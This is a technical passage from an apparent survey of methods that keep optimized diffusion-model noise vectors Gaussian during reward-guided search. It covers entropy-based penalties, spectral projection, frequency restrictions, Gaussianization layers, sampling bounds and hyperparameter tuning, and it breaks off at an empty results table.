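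Anyone implementing these penalties should check that the code squares the correlations. Parmar and colleagues describe a sum of squares, but their printed formula has no square, and neither does the one for motion. Without the square, a search would favour negative correlation over none. If the unsquared products are added over every distance in a row that wraps around, the total is the square of the row's sum minus the sum of its squares. At full resolution, a checkerboard's rows sum to zero, so they get the lowest score possible for any row with the same sum of squares.

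Even when the square is correct, the noise can still differ from white noise, because a correlation is an average. If half of all neighbouring pairs have a correlation of 0.5 and the other half −0.5, the average product is 0, as in white noise. But the joint distribution is different. A plot of all pairs, with one value on each axis, shows a faint cross instead of a round cloud.

### From one vector to a distribution

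A KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is 0 only if they are the same. Ideally, one would compute the divergence between the distribution that produced z and a Gaussian, but one vector is not enough to estimate the distribution it came from. Chang and colleagues instead treat the thousands of values in z as a sample and check whether they are distributed as in a typical Gaussian draw.

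They use two distributions from the same vector. One contains all single values, which should follow the ordinary bell curve. The other contains all pairs of adjacent values, which should form a round Gaussian cloud in two dimensions. For single values v, the estimated divergence is

D₁ = ½ · mean(v²) + ½ log(2π) + mean(log p̂(v))

where p̂ is the density of the values in z. The first term is the familiar pull towards zero. The last term counteracts it by pushing values out of crowded regions. The divergence for pairs, D₂, has the same form with two-dimensional points.

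Kernel density estimation gives a differentiable p̂ by replacing each value with a narrow Gaussian bump and averaging the bumps. An ordinary histogram would give no gradient, because moving a value slightly within its bin leaves the histogram unchanged. Chang and colleagues cite a rule for the width that gives the bumps a standard deviation of 0.14 for 16,384 single values. Comparing every value with every other would take 268 million comparisons, so they compare each value with 128 fixed bins. The penalty is still the slowest of the six they timed.

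Taken individually, the values in z can have a nearly normal distribution even when z contains a picture. In an example by Chang and colleagues, D₁ is 0.385 for a photograph's pixels, 0.028 for an image latent and 0.003 for Gaussian noise. Detecting the picture's smoothness requires looking at pairs of neighbouring values.

### Correcting for overlapping pairs

Each value belongs to several pairs, so adding up D₂ over all pairs counts it more than once. The correction comes from a Markov random field, a model in which, once a value's neighbours are known, more distant values provide no further information about it.

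In a chain of three values a, b and c, this means that

p(a, b, c) = p(a, b) · p(b, c) / p(b)

The value b appears in two pairs, so the formula divides by its own distribution once. On a grid that wraps around at the edges, each value appears in four pairs, which requires dividing three times. A grid of N values has 2N pairs, so the divergence of the whole vector is approximately

2N · D₂ − 3N · D₁

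This rule is exact for chains and trees. On a grid, which contains loops, it gives only the Bethe approximation. Dividing by the number of pairs gives the penalty that Chang and colleagues derive, D₂ − 1.5 D₁.

Despite the negative weight, the penalty still discourages a wrong distribution of values. D₂ equals 2D₁ + I, where I is the mutual information between neighbours, a measure of dependence that is 0 only if they are independent. The penalty therefore equals I + ½D₁, and both terms push towards Gaussian noise. For the cross-shaped example, I is about 0.025, even though the average correlation is 0.

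The shifted draw is a simple check on the formula. Its values are independent and have a mean of 0.1, so D₁ = 0.1²/2 = 0.005 and D₂ = 0.01. The formula gives 0.02N − 0.015N = 0.005N, which is exactly right. Without subtracting 0.015N, the result would be four times too large.

Chang and colleagues also tested the formula on correlated Gaussian fields whose true divergence they could calculate. Estimates from single values alone were 22% to 27% too low, and estimates from pairs without the correction were more than 200% too high. The corrected formula was off by 3% to 5%. These fields suit the method because each value depends directly only on its neighbours. The test shows that the loops cause little error here, but it doesn't cover noise with other kinds of dependence.

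### Coarser copies

Adjacent pairs contain little information about broad patterns, so Chang and colleagues apply the penalty to z and to two smaller copies, made by merging 2×2 and 4×4 blocks. Merging keeps the variance of white noise at 1, as in the checklist for the noise vector, so the target is the same Gaussian at every size. The penalty has a weight of 1 at full size, 0.5 at half size and 0.25 at quarter size.

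Each 2×2 merge adds four offsets and divides by 2, so it doubles the offset of the shifted draw. The offset is 0.1 at full size, 0.2 at half size and 0.4 at quarter size. D₁ is half the square of the offset, which gives 0.005, 0.02 and 0.08. Even after weighting, the coarsest copy contributes four times as much as the full-size vector.

The table gives approximate values of D₁ for the test vectors at d = 16,384. Chang and colleagues measured the values for the ordinary draw.

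| Vector | Full size | Half size | Quarter size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary draw | 0.003 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| Zero vector | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Shifted draw, increase over an ordinary one | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Checkerboard | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

At full size, the shift adds little more than chance does, but at quarter size it adds five times as much.

The checkerboard fails in every respect. It contains only the values +1 and −1, so its density has two spikes instead of a bell shape. Without the smoothing, the divergence would be infinite. The checkerboard's pairs occupy just two points, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so one value determines the other. Every 2×2 block adds up to 0, so the smaller copies have no variation and fail too.

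A vector with a high penalty can still be hard to repair. In a perfect checkerboard that wraps around, all the white squares have the same value and identical neighbours, so in exact arithmetic they stay equal, as they do under penalties on single values. Rounding errors, edges or a little added noise can break this symmetry, and the entropy term then pushes equal values apart. This may be one reason Chang and colleagues found checkerboards much harder to repair than image latents or reward gradients, and why the repair generally worked well only if the starting vector contained at least 25% noise.

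### Ablation on a checkerboard

Chang and colleagues nevertheless used a checkerboard to test the parts of their penalty. Its squares must have been at least eight values wide, because the divergence rises to 32 after merging 8×8 blocks. The table gives D₁ after optimization at a learning rate of 0.05.

| Penalty | Full size | Half size | Quarter size | Eighth size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting vector) | 1.634 | 2.898 | 8.647 | 32.386 |
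| Single values | 0.001 | 0.561 | 3.866 | 17.095 |
| Pairs | 0.001 | 0.146 | 1.906 | 9.045 |
| Pairs with correction | 0.002 | 0.090 | 1.223 | 6.674 |
| Single values, three sizes | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.463 |
| Pairs, three sizes | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.186 |
| Pairs with correction, three sizes | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.040 |
| Random draw, for comparison | 0.003 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.026 |

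The eighth-size column is the most informative because no penalty acted on that size, so it serves the same role as a held-out reward. The smaller copies made the largest difference there, reducing the corrected penalty's divergence from 6.7 to 0.04. With three sizes, the pairs and the correction still reduced the divergence from 0.46 to 0.04, close to the 0.026 of a true draw.

At the three sizes that the full penalty controls, minimizing it makes the optimized vector fit the Gaussian more closely than a true draw does, as also happens with MPGR. The difference is too small to suggest visible harm. Testing one pattern at one learning rate can't show how much each part matters in general, and Chang and colleagues say that results vary with the input.

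The published figures also list divergences for pairs (D₂), but these nearly equal the divergences for single values (D₁). For the photograph, they are 0.394 and 0.385. Since D₂ is at least 2D₁, the listed pair values must be on a different scale, so D₁ is the safer basis for comparison.

### Repairing a half-noise latent

MPGR did well on the half-noise cake latent, which is closer to what a reward search might produce. Chang and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each penalty, then used the repaired vectors to generate a photo of a house. The table again shows D₁.

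| Penalty | Full size | Half size | Quarter size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting vector) | 0.020 | 0.173 | 1.288 |
| Norm | 0.339 | 0.206 | 1.329 |
| KL on mean and variance | 0.013 | 0.183 | 1.334 |
| pix2pix-zero | 0.024 | 0.072 | 0.096 |
| ReNoise | 0.670 | 0.049 | 0.697 |
| MPGR | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.014 |
| Entropy-based | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Random draw, for comparison | 0.003 | 0.014 | 0.015 |

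At full size, the starting vector already looks almost normal. The cake is obvious only in the smaller copies, where the norm and KL penalties have no effect on it. pix2pix-zero's penalty removes most of it. The entropy-based penalty and MPGR both reach the level of a true draw.

The entropy-based penalty's lead over MPGR means little here, because D₁ at these three sizes is part of what the entropy-based penalty minimises. Chang and colleagues also compared the penalties on statistics that neither of these two minimises directly, including the full distribution of the spectrum's power, its phases, and the lengths of the four-channel vectors at each position. The entropy-based penalty stayed close to true noise over a wider range of learning rates. Counting only runs that had settled, they described its image quality as competitive with that of MPGR and ReNoise.

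Surprisingly, ReNoise's penalty sometimes led to very good images in that comparison, even though the noise was far from white. Chang and colleagues conclude that diffusion models may tolerate unusual statistics at low frequencies, which fits the finding in *It's Never Too Late* that extra low-frequency power can be useful.

### Matching noise to an image without the generator

Chang and colleagues also showed how much information can remain in noise that satisfies the penalty. They optimized z to correlate with the latent of a target image, while the entropy-based penalty kept z close to Gaussian. They never ran the diffusion model during the optimization. In one example, they used a picture of a frog and 12 different starting vectors, with 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.1.

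The 12 vectors produced very different frogs before the search and frogs in the target's pose afterwards. The same vectors worked in Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SD-Turbo, and with the prompt "A photo of a strawberry cake" they gave proper pictures of cake. The method relies on the known tendency of a diffusion model's output to resemble its starting noise in layout.

The weight of the correlation relative to the penalty needs careful tuning, and the best range differs between images. In the frog example, the correlation had to be weighted 50 to 75 times as heavily as the penalty. At higher weights z became a copy of the latent, and at lower weights it stayed random.

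A rough calculation shows why the penalty can fail to detect such a faint picture. For a true draw at d = 16,384, the correlation with any fixed image has a standard deviation of 0.008, so a correlation of 0.1 would be 13 standard deviations from zero. But if the latent is smooth, this correlation raises the variance of the quarter-size copy only from 1 to about 1.15, which adds 0.005 to D₁, when a true draw already scores 0.015. The length after merging 8×8 blocks would reveal the picture, as it does the faint left-right shift described with the checklist, but the penalty doesn't include that size.

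A reward search could use the same freedom to add a faint layout to the noise. If the resulting pictures stay within the generator's normal range, as the frogs and cakes apparently did, noise optimization is working as intended.

### Long-range structure

The penalty failed when Chang and colleagues started from the latent of a bat picture with no added noise. Large structures remained after the optimization, and the resulting vector produced a degraded picture of a house. They attribute this to the model covering only neighbouring values. At quarter size, two adjacent values together cover only eight of the 64 positions across the noise, so the penalty never compares regions farther apart than that. They consider a starting point without noise rare in practice.

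An eighth-size copy would extend the range, but at 8×8 values per channel, its four channels contain only 256 values in total, too few for a precise density estimate. Pix2pix-zero's penalty does go down to that size.

Adding more levels would still miss some patterns. If the right half of each channel repeats the left half, neighbouring values are still independent at every size the penalty uses, and their distribution is still Gaussian. The same is true if all four channels are copies of one another, because the penalty pairs only neighbours in space, not values from different channels at the same position. The checklist's tests of individual powers and of products between channels would detect both patterns and take little time to run alongside this penalty.

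## Restricting the updates instead of adding a penalty

With a penalty, optimization still favors drift whenever it raises the reward by more than it raises the penalty. A restriction removes this tradeoff because it limits how the noise vector can change instead of adding a term to the objective. The method can either correct every step or search over another variable that determines the noise.

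Restrictions differ in what they guarantee. Spherical updates fix the length of z and leave its direction free. Gradient preconditioning fixes about a thousand statistics of the frequency spectrum. Other methods use maps that turn one Gaussian vector into another. Their guarantee covers the whole distribution, but it fails once the reward influences which vector goes into the map.

### A spectrum without duplicates

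Gradient preconditioning (Hwang and Sung, ICML 2026) starts from MPGR's idea that the Fourier magnitudes of z should look like those of white noise. Hwang and Sung wanted to replace the penalty with a direct move to the nearest vector that meets this condition, but MPGR's loss has no known efficient formula for this. The Fourier coefficients of a real-valued vector come in pairs with equal magnitude, so correcting one group of coefficients disturbs another.

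Their compact spectrum keeps one coefficient from each pair. Only the constant wave (ẑ₀) and the fastest alternation (ẑ_{d/2}) have no partner. Both of these coefficients are real numbers, so they fit into a single complex one:

y₀ = (ẑ₀ + i·ẑ_{d/2}) / √2, and yₖ = ẑₖ for k = 1, …, d/2 − 1

These d/2 complex numbers determine z. If z is Gaussian, they are independent and their squared magnitudes average 1. Distances between vectors change only by a constant factor of √2, so the nearest allowed y gives the nearest allowed z.

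The method cuts y into blocks of 16 neighbouring frequencies, which makes 512 blocks for SDXL-Turbo and 2,048 for FLUX. In every block, it fixes the sum of the magnitudes and the sum of their squares at the values expected for true noise:

Σ|yₖ| = 16 · √π/2 ≈ 14.18 and Σ|yₖ|² = 16

The magnitudes in each block therefore have a mean of 0.886 and a standard deviation of 0.463. The second condition also fixes the length of z at √d.

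### The projection in closed form

Projecting a vector means finding the closest one that satisfies all these conditions. The conditions involve only magnitudes, so the projection leaves each coefficient's phase unchanged. (The phase is the angle that determines where a wave has its peaks.) The new magnitudes are

sₖ = c · max(|yₖ| − λ, 0)

where c and λ are numbers that make both sums correct. Hwang and Sung find them without any iterative search, by sorting the 16 magnitudes and working out how many remain above zero. If all 16 do, the formula reduces to

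sₖ = 0.886 + 0.463 · (|yₖ| − m)/t

where m and t are the mean and standard deviation of the block's original magnitudes. In other words, the projection standardizes the magnitudes within each block. If this would make the smallest ones negative, they become zero instead. At most three of the 16 can be zero, because 12 or fewer nonzero magnitudes cannot produce both sums.

The Fourier transform takes on the order of d log d operations, and sorting within blocks takes fewer. On FLUX, the projection took 0.04% of the running time.

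An ordinary draw almost never meets the conditions exactly. In true noise, the sum of squares in a block has a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of 4, and the projection removes this variation. The correction is still small: when Hwang and Sung projected a million draws with FLUX's dimensions, the cosine similarity between a draw and its projection never fell below 0.988.

### How much of a pattern can remain

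The two sums also limit every single magnitude. One coefficient is largest when the other 15 are equal, which gives

0.886 + √(0.2146 × 15) = 2.68

where 0.2146 is the variance of the magnitudes, 0.463². This limit determines how large a constant offset the noise can have. The coefficient of the constant wave, ẑ₀, equals √d times the average of z. It is also √2 times the real part of y₀, so it can't exceed √2 × 2.68 = 3.79. At d = 16,384, the average of z is therefore at most 3.79/128, or about 0.03. That is 3.8 standard deviations for a true draw, so the restriction is nearly as tight as a three-sigma check.

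The table shows what one projection does to the three test vectors.

| Vector | Result of one projection |
|---|---|
| Zero vector | Random noise of length 128 |
| Shifted draw | Offset falls from 0.1 to about 0.029 |
| Checkerboard | Correlation with the original pattern falls from 1 to about 0.08 |

The zero vector has no phases to preserve. Where a coefficient is exactly zero, Hwang and Sung add random noise with a size of one millionth, which the projection then scales up to normal size. The checkerboard, stored row by row, has only 64 nonzero Fourier coefficients, the largest with a magnitude of about 81. The projection sets each of their magnitudes to 2.68 and likewise fills the rest of the spectrum with noise. The result's correlation with the checkerboard is 0.08, which is still about ten standard deviations from zero, but the pattern is faint.

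Two constructed examples show what the conditions do not rule out. In the first, all the waves peak at the same position and add up to one noise value of about 0.886 × 128 = 113, even though every block has the correct sums. This resembles the single spike that MPGR barely penalises.

In the other example, every fourth frequency has a magnitude of 1.69 and the rest have 0.62. Each block again has the correct sums. But if the four channels follow one another in the vector, values at the same position in different channels have a correlation of about 0.62 instead of 0. The projection allows both vectors, though a reward search may never produce either.

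### Projecting the gradient, the vector or both

"Preconditioning" refers to projecting the reward gradient at each step before passing it to Adam. The projection weakens dominant frequencies and strengthens faint ones, so a reward that mainly favours smooth patterns changes all parts of the spectrum about equally. Since the phases stay the same, no frequency component opposes the original gradient, and the projected gradient still points in a direction that increases the reward. Adam's step may not point in such a direction, because Adam rescales each value separately.

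Even if each step looks like noise, the sum of the steps may not. If the projected gradient never changed, 100 steps would add the same pattern 100 times, and the vector would grow far beyond its normal length.

Hwang and Sung's paper is inconsistent about whether the noise vector itself is projected. Its method section says that the vector doesn't have to meet the conditions, and the pseudocode projects only the gradient. According to the implementation details, however, the experiments projected both the gradient and the vector at every iteration. An ablation in the appendix, with Aesthetic Score on FLUX as the target, confirms that the full method uses both projections and shows the effect of leaving out the vector projection.

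| Version | Aesthetic Score (target) | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 5.99 | 0.2192 | 0.2958 | 0.830 |
| Gradient projected | 8.65 | 0.2176 | 0.2894 | 0.768 |
| Gradient and vector projected | 8.91 | 0.2203 | 0.2986 | 0.855 |

All three held-out scores ended below their starting values when only the gradient was projected, but slightly above them with both projections. Implementing the pseudocode as printed will therefore give most of the reward without protecting the held-out scores.

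Hwang and Sung conclude that the higher reward comes mainly from projecting the gradient. Their comparison doesn't include a version that uses the ordinary gradient and projects only the vector, so it's unclear how much of the gain requires the preconditioned gradient and how much would come from any search that returns to the set after every step.

The method has no penalty weight, but it still requires choosing a block size. With a single block covering all of FLUX's spectrum, one coefficient could reach 84.7 instead of 2.68, and HPSv2 fell to 0.262, well below its starting value. Block sizes of 8, 16 and 32 kept HPSv2 close to its starting value or above it.

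### Moving only the low frequencies

A simpler restriction is to leave most of the original noise sample unchanged. *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this to make a fast generator's images for the same prompt less alike. For each new image, the method optimizes the noise so that the image's features overlap less with those of earlier images.

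They split the starting noise into low and high frequencies. The high-frequency part stays exactly as drawn. The low-frequency part u keeps its length r but can change direction, so it moves on a smaller sphere. Each step removes the high frequencies from the gradient, then the component along u, and rotates u by an angle φ towards the remaining direction h, scaled to length 1:

u ← u cos φ + r h sin φ

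The one-step version uses an angle of 30°, and the four-step version uses 20° per step. Specifying an angle makes the step size independent of the gradient's length.

The cutoff is 15% of the highest frequency. For SDXL-Turbo's noise, this leaves 145 of the 4,096 frequencies in each channel free to change, or 580 of 16,384 dimensions in total. Even if the search flipped the sign of every low-frequency component, the noise would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.93 with the original draw.

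Shi and colleagues tested each constraint separately on FLUX.2 [klein], a four-step model, with four optimization steps. CLIP-IQA in the table measures image quality without a reference image.

| What stays fixed | CLIP score | CLIP-IQA | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (ordinary draws) | 0.338 | 0.630 | 0.313 |
| High frequencies and length | 0.332 | 0.610 | 0.294 |
| High frequencies | 0.329 | 0.605 | 0.290 |
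| Length | 0.301 | 0.490 | 0.255 |

Fixing only the vector's length led to severe high-frequency artifacts and distorted shapes. This is direct evidence that a vector can cause damage without leaving the sphere. The size of the effect is less certain because Shi and colleagues used the same update magnitude for all versions. If that means the same rotation angle, the vector with only its length fixed moved about five times as far, because its sphere is about five times as large.

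The low frequencies are only weakly constrained. Their combined length is about √580 = 24, and a search could put all of it into a constant offset of 24/128 = 0.19. The shifted draw would still satisfy the constraint on length, even though its offset is more than six times what Hwang and Sung's conditions allow. The experiments also provide little evidence about reward hacking, because they optimized for variety. A search that optimizes a preference reward might exploit a smooth pattern that would not help a search for variety.

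### Maps that keep Gaussian noise Gaussian

Adding fresh noise σε to a Gaussian vector makes it too long, as an optimizer's random steps do. Shrinking z first avoids this:

z′ = √(1 − σ²) z + σε

If z and ε are independent standard Gaussian draws, then z′ = √(1 − σ²) z + σε is also standard Gaussian, because the variances add up to (1 − σ²) + σ² = 1. Kim and colleagues describe how Neighbor GRPO, a method that trains a generator with a reward, uses this formula to make variations of a shared starting vector. At σ = 0.2, each variation has a correlation of 0.98 with the original.

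The result depends on choosing both z and ε without regard to the reward. A search that can set ε freely can produce any vector, including the checkerboard. Rotations have the same problem. Every fixed rotation keeps Gaussian noise Gaussian, but for any draw there is a rotation that turns it into a checkerboard of the same length. Leaving the noise unchanged also preserves the distribution, but this does not prevent drift.

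Such a map therefore guarantees nothing about a vector once the reward has influenced the map or its input. Any remaining guarantee depends on how freely the optimizer could choose either one to increase the reward.

### An optimized mean and variance

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *InitNO*, rely on a distribution that the search itself adjusts. They keep the original draw ε fixed and optimize a mean μ and a standard deviation σ at every position:

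z = μ + σε

The objective uses two scores computed from the attention maps of Stable Diffusion v1.4, which show how strongly each part of the image responds to each word and to the other parts. For a prompt such as "a cat and a dog", one score is high if either animal receives too little attention, and the other is high if the two animals' regions overlap. The search lowers both scores together with 500 times the KL divergence between the adjusted distribution and a standard Gaussian.

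Guo and colleagues treat z as a draw from this adjusted distribution, which would be correct if they had chosen μ and σ without looking at ε. But they optimize both for this particular ε, so a low divergence doesn't show that z is typical. With one mean per position, the search could in principle reach any vector.

In practice, the divergence penalizes distance from the original draw. Changing μ by 0.1 at each position adds 0.1²/2 = 0.005 per position to the divergence, whether the changes all have the same sign or random signs. Even when averaged over positions, the penalty is 2.5 after weighting by 500. The two attention scores together cannot exceed 1.5, so no improvement in them could offset this penalty.

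Stopping early limits drift further. The search ends as soon as the two attention scores fall below 0.2 and 0.3 respectively. If this doesn't happen within 50 Adam steps, the method starts again from a new draw, up to five times in all, and then uses the best vector it has found. Guo and colleagues show that without the divergence term, the noise can leave the Gaussian distribution and the images become distorted.

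### Gaussianization layers

A different approach lets the search change a variable v freely and computes the noise from it in a way that removes non-Gaussian features. Li (2021), in *Differentiable Gaussianization Layers for Inverse Problems Regularized by Deep Generative Models*, cuts v into small patches and applies five operations:

1. Whitening removes correlations within the patches.
2. Independent component analysis (ICA) rotates the patches so that their components become as independent as possible.
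3. A Yeo–Johnson transformation corrects skewness, using one adjustable number.
4. A Lambert transformation pulls in extreme values, using another.
5. Standardization sets the mean to 0 and the variance to 1.

The operations come in this order because the KL divergence of a patch is the sum of two parts, the dependence between its components and the departure of each component from a Gaussian. Rotating the patch doesn't change the sum. ICA picks the rotation that moves as much of it as possible into the second part, which can then be removed by transforming each component separately.

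The layers fit their parameters to the current v at every iteration, and the gradient passes through this fitting. If the patches are already Gaussian, the output should be approximately Gaussian too. If they aren't, the layers make them more Gaussian, which a plain rotation or mixing formula would not do.

Li tested the layers on reconstructing brain scans from one eighth of the usual measurements, with StyleGAN2 as the generator, then repeated the test with ten times as much noise power in the measurements. The table gives the average closeness to the true image in decibels. All four versions include standardization.

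| Operations | Less noise | More noise |
|---|---|---|
| Standardization only | 26.93 | 22.98 |
| Whitening | 27.08 | 22.94 |
| ICA | 27.91 | 25.22 |
| ICA and Yeo–Johnson | 27.99 | 25.48 |

Whitening, which removes correlations within patches, made almost no difference on its own. ICA contributed nearly all of the gain. With half of the measurements available instead of an eighth, the layers scored 32.41 decibels, below the 32.90 of a plain constraint on length. As with other inverse problems, the search can drift less when the measurements are good.

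The layers treat the patches as an unordered collection. Sorting the patches of an ordinary draw from darkest to brightest would produce a brightness gradient that the layers leave in place. They have the same weakness as penalties that shuffle the noise, but only for patterns larger than a patch.

### Picking the best of several draws

The simplest restriction is to use the reward only to select among fresh draws of noise. Suppose a test rejects ordinary noise with probability p. The highest-reward draw among n independent draws can fail the test only if at least one of the n draws fails, which happens with probability at most np. This bound holds for every reward and for any test fixed in advance.

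The length test from *StressDream*, for instance, rejects at most one ordinary draw in a million, so the best of 200 draws fails it with a probability of at most 0.02%. The bound is looser for weaker tests. A single three-sigma check rejects 0.27% of ordinary draws, which raises the bound for the best of 200 to 54%.

Gradient ascent constructs a new vector at each step instead of choosing among independent draws, so no such bound applies and it reaches much higher rewards. In Hwang and Sung's test on FLUX, the average Aesthetic Score was 5.99 for a single draw, 6.53 for the best of 60 and 6.65 for the best of 200.

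If the scores for a prompt follow a bell curve, these numbers imply a standard deviation of about 0.24. Matching MPGR's score of 7.13 by random sampling would then take about a million draws, and matching the 8.91 from gradient preconditioning would take more than 10³³. The true distribution may have a heavier tail, which would reduce both numbers. Still, ordinary sampling would probably almost never produce the highest-scoring images, even though their noise has the required spectrum.

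### Sampling instead of maximising

Between random draws and full optimization lies the reward-tilted distribution, which Kim and colleagues define as

p*(z) ∝ p₀(z) · exp(R(z)/λ)

Here p₀ is the standard Gaussian density, R is the reward on noise vectors, and λ sets how strongly the reward counts. Maximising p* would pull z towards zero, just as minimising the negative log-density does. Sampling from p* avoids this because the probability of landing at a given distance from the centre depends on the volume there as well as the density.

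Langevin methods sample by combining gradient steps with fresh noise. *Psi-Sampler* (2025) uses a version called preconditioned Crank–Nicolson Langevin to choose starting noise. In its standard form, with a = √(1 − σ²), each step proposes

z′ = a z + (1 − a) ∇R(z)/λ + σε

and then accepts or rejects the proposal at random, with a probability that corrects the remaining error. If the reward is constant, this is exactly the mixing formula above. *Psi-Sampler* describes keeping the K best of N ordinary draws as a cruder way to approximate the same distribution.

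Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also samples z, but it gives z a random momentum and follows its motion for a while before accepting or rejecting the result. Han and Wang mention a method called N-HMC, which uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to find noise vectors consistent with a measurement.

A bound similar to np applies here. The density p* is never more than exp(Δ/λ) times p₀, where Δ is the gap between the highest possible reward and the average one. If a sample from p₀ fails a test with probability p, a sample from p* therefore fails it with probability at most p · exp(Δ/λ). If Δ is 3, the factor is about 20 for λ = 1 but over three million for λ = 0.2. Lowering λ loosens the bound, as taking more draws does. The bound applies to exact samples from p*, which a sampler that stops too early may not produce.

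### A bound for learned corrections

LeNO, the model that Kim and colleagues train to correct noise without a search, also limits drift. A network computes a correction μ(z) for a starting vector z. LeNO adds ημ(z) and fresh noise σε to z, then rescales the result to the original length of z.

If μ is zero, the output is exactly Gaussian, because adding noise without a preferred direction keeps the direction of z uniformly random, and rescaling restores its length. For any other μ, Kim and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the corrected noise and a standard Gaussian is at most

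η²/(2σ²) · average of ‖μ(z)‖²

The proof compares two processes that differ only in the correction they add, which is centred on ημ(z) in one and on zero in the other. The formula is the average divergence between these two corrections. Both processes then add the correction to z and rescale, and applying the same operations to two distributions can't increase the divergence between them.

The fresh noise is essential because the bound becomes infinite as σ approaches zero. The bound is also loose. Kim and colleagues use σ = 0.2 for images. At that value, with d = 16,384, if the network raised every noise value by 0.1, the true divergence would be about 80, but the bound would be 2,048.

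Even a divergence of 1 allows a vector to fail, up to about 9.5% of the time, a test that standard Gaussian noise fails once in a million draws. To keep the bound that low, the correction ημ(z) could have a typical length of at most 0.28, compared with 128 for the noise vector. Training penalises large corrections but doesn't enforce this limit, so the bound is more useful as a reason for the penalty than as proof that the corrected noise is typical.

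Kim and colleagues trained separate versions on SDXL-Turbo for Aesthetic Score, PickScore and ImageReward. After 800 training steps, the variety of images for the same prompt was 99% to 106% of its original level, and two held-out measures of image quality had risen in all three versions. The rewards rose only modestly with full training, for example from 5.34 to 5.46 on Aesthetic Score.

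## Setting the strength and comparing the methods

Preconditioning removes the penalty weight, but users of any of these methods still have to choose the step size, the gradient limit, the number of steps and which image to keep. These choices determine how far the noise moves, so they can affect a comparison as much as the regularizer does, and they vary widely between published tests.

| Test | Optimizer | Learning rate | Gradient clip | Steps | Penalty weight |
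|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNO | Nesterov momentum | 5 | 0.1 | 50 | 0.01 |
| Tang and colleagues | Adam | 0.01 | None given | Set by time | 1 or 0.1 |
| Hwang and colleagues | Nesterov momentum | 0.1 or 1 | 0.01 | 500 | 2, rescaled |
| Hwang and Sung, FLUX | Adam | 0.02 | 0.03 | 200 | 2, fixed or rescaled |
| Hwang and Sung, SDXL-Turbo | Adam | 0.1 | 0.03 | 50 | 2, fixed or rescaled |
| Chang and colleagues, aesthetics | Plain gradient steps | 5 | 0.5 | 200 | 0.1, with a factor for each penalty |

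### Step size

The largest possible step as a share of the noise vector's length is more useful for comparing the methods than the learning rates in the table. With plain gradient steps and a clip on the gradient's overall length, this share is the learning rate times the clip, divided by √d. For Chang and colleagues it is 5 × 0.5 / 128, or about 2%. In ReNO it is at most 0.4% before momentum enlarges the step. Adam moves each value by at most roughly the learning rate, so it can change the vector by about 2% per step in the FLUX test and 10% in the SDXL-Turbo test.

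A clip can also limit each value of the gradient separately. Hwang and colleagues give a clip of 0.01 but don't specify which kind. If it limits the gradient's overall length, their 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 could move FLUX's noise by at most 5 in total, or 2% of its length, even with momentum. If it limits each value, every value of the noise could move by 5. The second reading seems more likely, because a 2% change would be unlikely to turn photographs into cartoons.

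Steps also need to be smaller when the gradient is unreliable. For rewards without a usable gradient, Tang and colleagues estimate one from a few slightly altered images. With Aesthetic Score, they had to reduce Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 because the search could otherwise diverge.

### Fixed and rescaled weights

With a fixed weight λ, the noise drifts until the penalty's pull balances the reward's push. For the norm regularizer, whose gradient is about 2δ when the length is off by δ, the balance is at

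δ = a/(2λ)

where a is the part of the reward gradient that points along z. If a is 0.02, ReNO's weight of 0.01 leaves the vector 1 too long, and a weight of 0.1 leaves it 0.1 too long. The right weight therefore depends on the scale of the reward.

Rescaling removes this dependence. If g is the reward gradient and h is the direction that lowers the penalty, the search follows

g + λ · (‖g‖/‖h‖) · h

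With a weight of λ = 2, the penalty's contribution is now always twice as long as the reward's. If the two point in opposite directions, their sum points in the penalty's direction whenever λ is above 1. If they are perpendicular, the length of the reward's contribution is 1/√(1 + λ²) of the length of the sum, which is 89% at λ = 0.5, 45% at λ = 2 and 24% at λ = 4.

The drawback of rescaling is that the penalty doesn't weaken near its target. A fixed-weight norm penalty fades as the length approaches the target, but a rescaled one keeps pushing at full strength, so the length jumps back and forth across it. This does little harm when the steps are small. MPGR's gradient is mostly random near typical noise, so rescaling it keeps adding new noise.

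A penalty doesn't always lower the reward. LeNO, the network that Kim and colleagues train to correct noise, raised ImageReward by 0.189 without its KL penalty, with a win rate of 69%. With a penalty weight of 0.01, the gain was 0.250 and the win rate was 76%. The margins of error are about 0.1 on each gain, so they overlap. Much larger weights limited the correction.

### An order for tuning

The learning rate, the weight and the number of steps affect one another, so it helps to set them in a fixed order, using a few prompts typical of the intended use.

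1. **Set the step size.** Turn the penalty off and find a learning rate at which the reward rises steadily. Then run the penalty without a reward on a fresh Gaussian draw, at the same learning rate. The draw should still pass the drift checklist afterwards. With plain gradient steps, the norm regularizer multiplies a small error in length by 1 − 2ηλ at each step, so the error grows if ηλ exceeds 1.
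2. **Raise the weight.** Start low and double the weight until the optimized vectors fail the checklist about as rarely as fresh draws do. If the target reward ends below its starting value, the weight is too high. If no weight gives both a rising reward and typical noise, a shorter search or a restricted update is the better choice.
3. **Choose the number of steps.** Record the held-out rewards every ten steps or so, average them over the prompts, and stop where they start to fall for good. One dip is not enough, since a held-out reward can recover, as ImageReward did with MPGR on FLUX.

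Once a held-out reward has been used to choose the stopping point, it is no longer an independent check, because the choice favours steps where that reward happened to be high. The final images then need a person to look at them or another score, preferably from a model that doesn't share a backbone with either the optimized or the held-out reward.

The weight needs checking again after the learning rate changes. For example, *It's Never Too Late* uses ReNO's weight of 0.01 when it optimizes several images together. That weight may not suit the paper's searches for one image at a time, which take 25 steps at a learning rate of 3 with a clip of 0.15.

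### SDXL-Turbo: aesthetics

Chang and colleagues compared six regularizers on SDXL-Turbo, with four images for each of 45 prompts such as "A photo of a horse". All columns except the target are held-out scores.

| Regularizer | Aesthetic Score (target) | CLIP score | HPSv2 | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
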